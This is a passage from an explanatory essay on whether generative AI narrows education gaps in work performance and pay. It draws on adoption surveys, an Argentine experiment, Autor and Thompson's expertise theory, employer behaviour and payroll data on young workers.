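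The calculation assumes that people who get AI gain as much as their group did on average in the experiment, and that everyone else scores like the control group. It also treats American graduates as if they were the higher-education group in Argentina. Its most doubtful assumption is that everybody does the same work. In a survey of American workers, about 81% of computer programmers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 11% of maids and housekeepers (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). Much of the education gap in use must come from such differences between occupations. A housekeeper who doesn't use AI isn't falling behind a programmer at answering business emails, because that isn't part of a housekeeper's job.

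Ideally, we would compare AI use among people who do the same task. Bick and colleagues come close by asking workers which of ten tasks typical of their occupation they perform, and which of those they do with AI. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in use. Adding education, race, sex and age raises this to 13%, while adding a separate term for each worker raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for most of their tasks and others for almost none, and education explains little of this difference among people doing the same task.

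Even so, a small difference in use could matter. Suppose half the people who do some task are graduates, and 30% of the graduates use AI for it compared with 20% of the others. This difference would explain only about 1% of the variation in use, so those results could easily miss it. Yet the others would be using AI at only 0.67 times the graduates' rate, which is enough to cancel the narrowing. When only a minority of workers use AI for a task, a lead of a few percentage points among graduates can outweigh the larger benefit that non-graduates get from using it. The same lead would matter much less if nearly everyone used AI.

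Using AI for one task may also lead workers to use it for others. Bick and colleagues found that workers who were already using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Early users may just be keener, but workers were also more likely to use AI for a given task if many people use AI for their other tasks. If people learn this way, having a job with one obvious use for a chatbot makes it easier to start, and graduates hold more of those jobs.

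### When the boss can see

Some people hold back from using a tool they have. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 American freelancers sorted images into categories, saw an AI's recommendation and decided whether to change their answer. A personnel specialist then rated them, and the ratings partly determined who was invited back at double the pay.

Freelancers who knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Those who knew that the specialist would also see how often they switched did so in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy was lower as a result, at 76.4% instead of 79.1%. They gave up correct answers to look less dependent on AI, even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only their likely accuracy on the same AI-assisted task.

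They had some reason to worry. Almog later had returning freelancers rate one another. The raters marked a person down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, even though their own pay depended on being paired with someone accurate.

The effect was similar across demographic groups, so this kind of embarrassment may weaken AI's equalizing effect without reversing it. If it cut use by the same 14% in both education groups, the gap would fall by about 0.35 SD instead of 0.41. This is only a guess, because accepting a recommendation about an image is quite different from having a chatbot write an email.

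Other people's use of AI can also make someone more likely to use it. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 parents in the US, Canada and the UK on how much they would pay for a premium AI subscription for their teenager. Parents offered much more when they believed more of the other teenagers were using AI. Workers may not respond like parents worried about their child's place in class, but if they do, AI use will cluster where colleagues already use it. Graduates tend to work with other graduates, so clustering would probably favor them.

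### Easier work can pay less

Even if everyone had the tool and used it equally, pay would still depend on how many other people could do the same work.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which require knowledge that few people have. In their theory, if a machine takes over those expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment in the occupation rises and its pay falls. If the machine takes over the simple tasks instead, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and their pay rises.

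In a hypothetical town, 100 analysts who can work out why a restaurant is failing earn $30 an hour, and 200 clerks earn $18. An AI assistant now lets the clerks do the analysts' job, and they are willing to switch for $22. Employers no longer need to pay $30, so the analysts' wage falls to $22. At that wage employers want 160 analysts, so 60 clerks become analysts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
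| Average pay of the original analysts | $30 | $22 |
| Average pay of the original clerks | $18 | $19.20 |
| Pay gap | $12 | $2.80 |

The pay gap has closed by about three-quarters. But the clerks gained only $1.20 on average, and most of the narrowing came from the $8 that each analyst lost. Employers, or their customers, kept the difference. (The example holds the wage for clerical work at $18, though it would probably rise once 60 clerks had left.)

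The opposite happened to proofreaders, whose pay rose while their number fell. They used to compare printed proofs with a manuscript and mark the typesetter's mistakes, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains in a summary of the theory. Digital publishing made that unnecessary, and the remaining work was closer to editing. The higher wage doesn't help someone with little schooling who could once have got the job but no longer can.

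Autor and Thompson found both patterns in data on past automation. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had removed simple tasks, and the opposite happened where it had removed expert tasks. Because the data cover earlier technology, we can't tell from these results how large the effects of chatbots will be.

In the burger task, the assistant helped with the expert part, finding the cause of the delays. Cruces and colleagues likewise interpret their result as a fall in the expertise the task requires. If so, the theory suggests that more people could get this sort of work and that those who already had it would earn less. For example, an employee with a degree who used to be the only person in the office able to write such a reply would have a weaker case for a raise.

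The outcome for a whole job could be the opposite of the outcome for one task. If answering emails is the easy part of a restaurant manager's week and the rest is negotiating with suppliers and keeping good cooks, automating the emails makes the average hour of work harder. Employers might then ask for more qualifications. The experiment can't show which case applies, because participants did a single task rather than a whole job.

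### What employers might do

An employer who can't observe how well applicants work with AI may keep using degrees to choose among them. In the experiment, schooling was a very weak predictor of who would write a good email once people had the assistant. A restaurant chain that kept interviewing only graduates would reject people who could do this task about as well. The education gap in pay would then stay the same no matter how small the gap in performance became.

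Employers might still have other good reasons to ask about degrees. The education gap was larger on the questions participants answered without the assistant, and a manager who has to explain the delays in a meeting can't always consult a chatbot first. Employers also use degrees as a sign of persistence or reliability, which the experiment didn't measure.

Companies have some choice about how to rearrange the work. According to MIT Sloan's article on Autor and Thompson's research, managers can build specialized, well-paid roles around the expert tasks that remain, or use automation to open jobs to more people. With the same AI assistant, one company could hire high school graduates as junior analysts, while another could keep two highly paid analysts and lay off the rest.

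The boss, Ramiro, could also do without the employee. Most users asked the assistant for a complete draft, and he could have done the same by pasting in his own email. He would then pay a person only for how much better their reply was than the one he could get by himself in a minute. If AI is almost as productive without a worker, an employer has little reason to pay for that worker, even one who has become much more productive with AI.

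Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66% of firms used AI to augment workers' tasks, while only 2% reported cutting employment because of it. But employment did tend to fall at firms that had built AI into business functions and invested in it operationally. After accounting for these factors, the researchers found that employees' own use of AI for their tasks was not associated with a decline. These are correlations, and firms that were already shrinking may have been quicker to automate. The experiment in Argentina tested something like employees' own use, so its results may have little bearing on firms that redesign a whole department around AI.

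### Autor's hope and Acemoglu's doubts

In 2024 David Autor argued that AI could help rebuild middle-class jobs. Computers had made information easy to get, which mainly benefited the minority of people with degrees who were paid to make decisions with it. As Quartz summarized his argument, AI could let many more workers take on high-stakes decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly educated people.

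The experiment supports one part of Autor's argument, since people with less schooling who used the assistant scored higher than people with more schooling who didn't. But the task required no professional knowledge, and a mistake in an email about burgers has few consequences, so the result is weak evidence that AI could enable a nurse to make a diagnosis that currently requires a doctor. The argument also depends on employers and licensing boards allowing people to do the new work, which a performance test can't establish.

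His hope fits his theory of expertise better than it might seem. If more people can do expert work, the premium for being an expert falls, as it did for the analysts in the town. People who move up into the work gain, while those already doing it lose. Whether this rebuilds the middle class depends on how far pay falls and how many new positions open up. The number of new positions depends on how much more of the work customers want when it is cheaper.

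Daron Acemoglu, also writing in 2024, cautioned that AI's effects on the labor market might be smaller and less equally shared than the early discussion suggested. One reason to take this seriously is that being more productive at a task doesn't guarantee more work. If six clerks answer all of a company's email, and AI lets each handle twice as much, the company may need only three of them, even though the tool helped all six equally.

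Acemoglu and Autor have since published *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with Simon Johnson. Cruces and colleagues cite it alongside Autor's earlier paper as an account of AI's potential to spread skills more widely. Acemoglu may still have his doubts, because one can think that AI could be built to help less-educated workers and also expect that companies, left alone, will mostly build something else.

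Autor's more recent work is also less confident about the future of work. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider scenarios from gradual automation to human labor becoming obsolete, and they think it is very hard to know which occupations will do well. With three other co-authors, Autor has also studied jobs that didn't previously exist. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new kinds of work pay more because few people yet have the expertise for them, and governments can help create them. Building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers in the US into better-paid jobs that required more expertise. If AI produces new work of this kind, the people who learn it first may matter more for the pay gap than the people who catch up on existing tasks.

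### Lombardi's advice

María Lombardi argues in a May 2026 commentary in The Asset that whether AI narrows or widens inequality will depend less on the technology than on the companies and institutions that shape its use. She worries that AI could add to the lead of people who are already ahead, because the push for adoption is strongest in industries such as tech, where some large firms now require employees to use AI and consider that use in performance reviews.

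She recommends investing in training, broadening access and helping less-educated workers use the tools productively. She also wants rules and incentives that encourage companies to use AI to complement workers instead of replacing them.

The case for access is strong because a difference in use can easily cancel the benefit. The case for training is weaker, since the experiment never tested the assistant without the tutorial. There does seem to be demand for training. In the New York Fed survey, workers without it said they would give up an average of 11.4% of their salary for an otherwise identical job that offered it, and people without a degree were willing to give up more than graduates. But the question was hypothetical, and about 61% of those without training would have given up nothing.

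Lombardi also warns that AI may be reducing entry-level hiring, which less-educated workers rely on to get started. The concern is reasonable, but the jobs at risk may not be theirs. *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (Athreya, 2026) reports that firms in an August 2025 New York Fed survey expected AI to reduce their hiring, especially of college-educated workers. If that happened, the education gap in employment could shrink because graduates did worse, even if less-educated workers did no better.

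### What the jobs data show

There is little sign so far of large job losses from AI. In September 2026 the New York Fed (2026) reported that layoffs remained uncommon among firms in its region. Some firms had hired fewer people because of AI and others had hired people to help them use it, but the most common response was to retrain existing staff.

The evidence about young workers is more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

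The 19% is a difference between two groups of young people, not a fall in the number of jobs. Suppose employment in both groups started at 100. The figure would be 19% if employment fell to 89 in the exposed occupations and grew to 110 in the less exposed ones. It would also be 19% if employment fell to 81 in the exposed occupations and stayed at 100 in the less exposed ones.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK, and it dates their start to 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so something other than AI may have started the decline, even if AI later made it worse.

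*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI adoption in Europe and the US and found no clear evidence that employment had changed in industries that adopted more of it. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a decline among the youngest workers in certain occupations might not show up in an industry average.

A more direct challenge is to how researchers decide which occupations are exposed, usually from predictions of what AI could do or from records of what people ask chatbots. In their work on tasks, Bick and colleagues found that such predictions explained 5% to 53% of the variation in actual use across occupations. They think measures built from chatbot records are probably inaccurate, and they list a 2026 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors among those that used them. For example, a standard exposure score implies that 61% of customer service representatives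 would use AI, but only 30% do.

If few representatives use AI, it is harder to blame AI for the falling number of young representatives. But a company that puts a chatbot on its website may need fewer representatives even if those who remain never use AI, and a survey of people who still have the job can't detect this.

None of these figures shows whether AI narrows the education gap in performance. The payroll study compares younger with older workers and more exposed with less exposed occupations, not people with different schooling on the same task. An unemployed 23-year-old programmer, for example, may well have a degree. The ages also hardly overlap, since the participants in Argentina were between 25 and 45.

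Employment in an occupation can fall even when AI has narrowed the productivity gaps between its workers, because employers may need fewer of them, and it can hold steady when those gaps haven't narrowed. Testing whether the experiment's result holds in the labor market would require records of schooling, pay and quality of work for people in the same job, some of whom got AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. Testing whether the result matters for inequality would also require data on people who don't have the job yet, and on whether employers start hiring people without degrees for work that used to require a degree.
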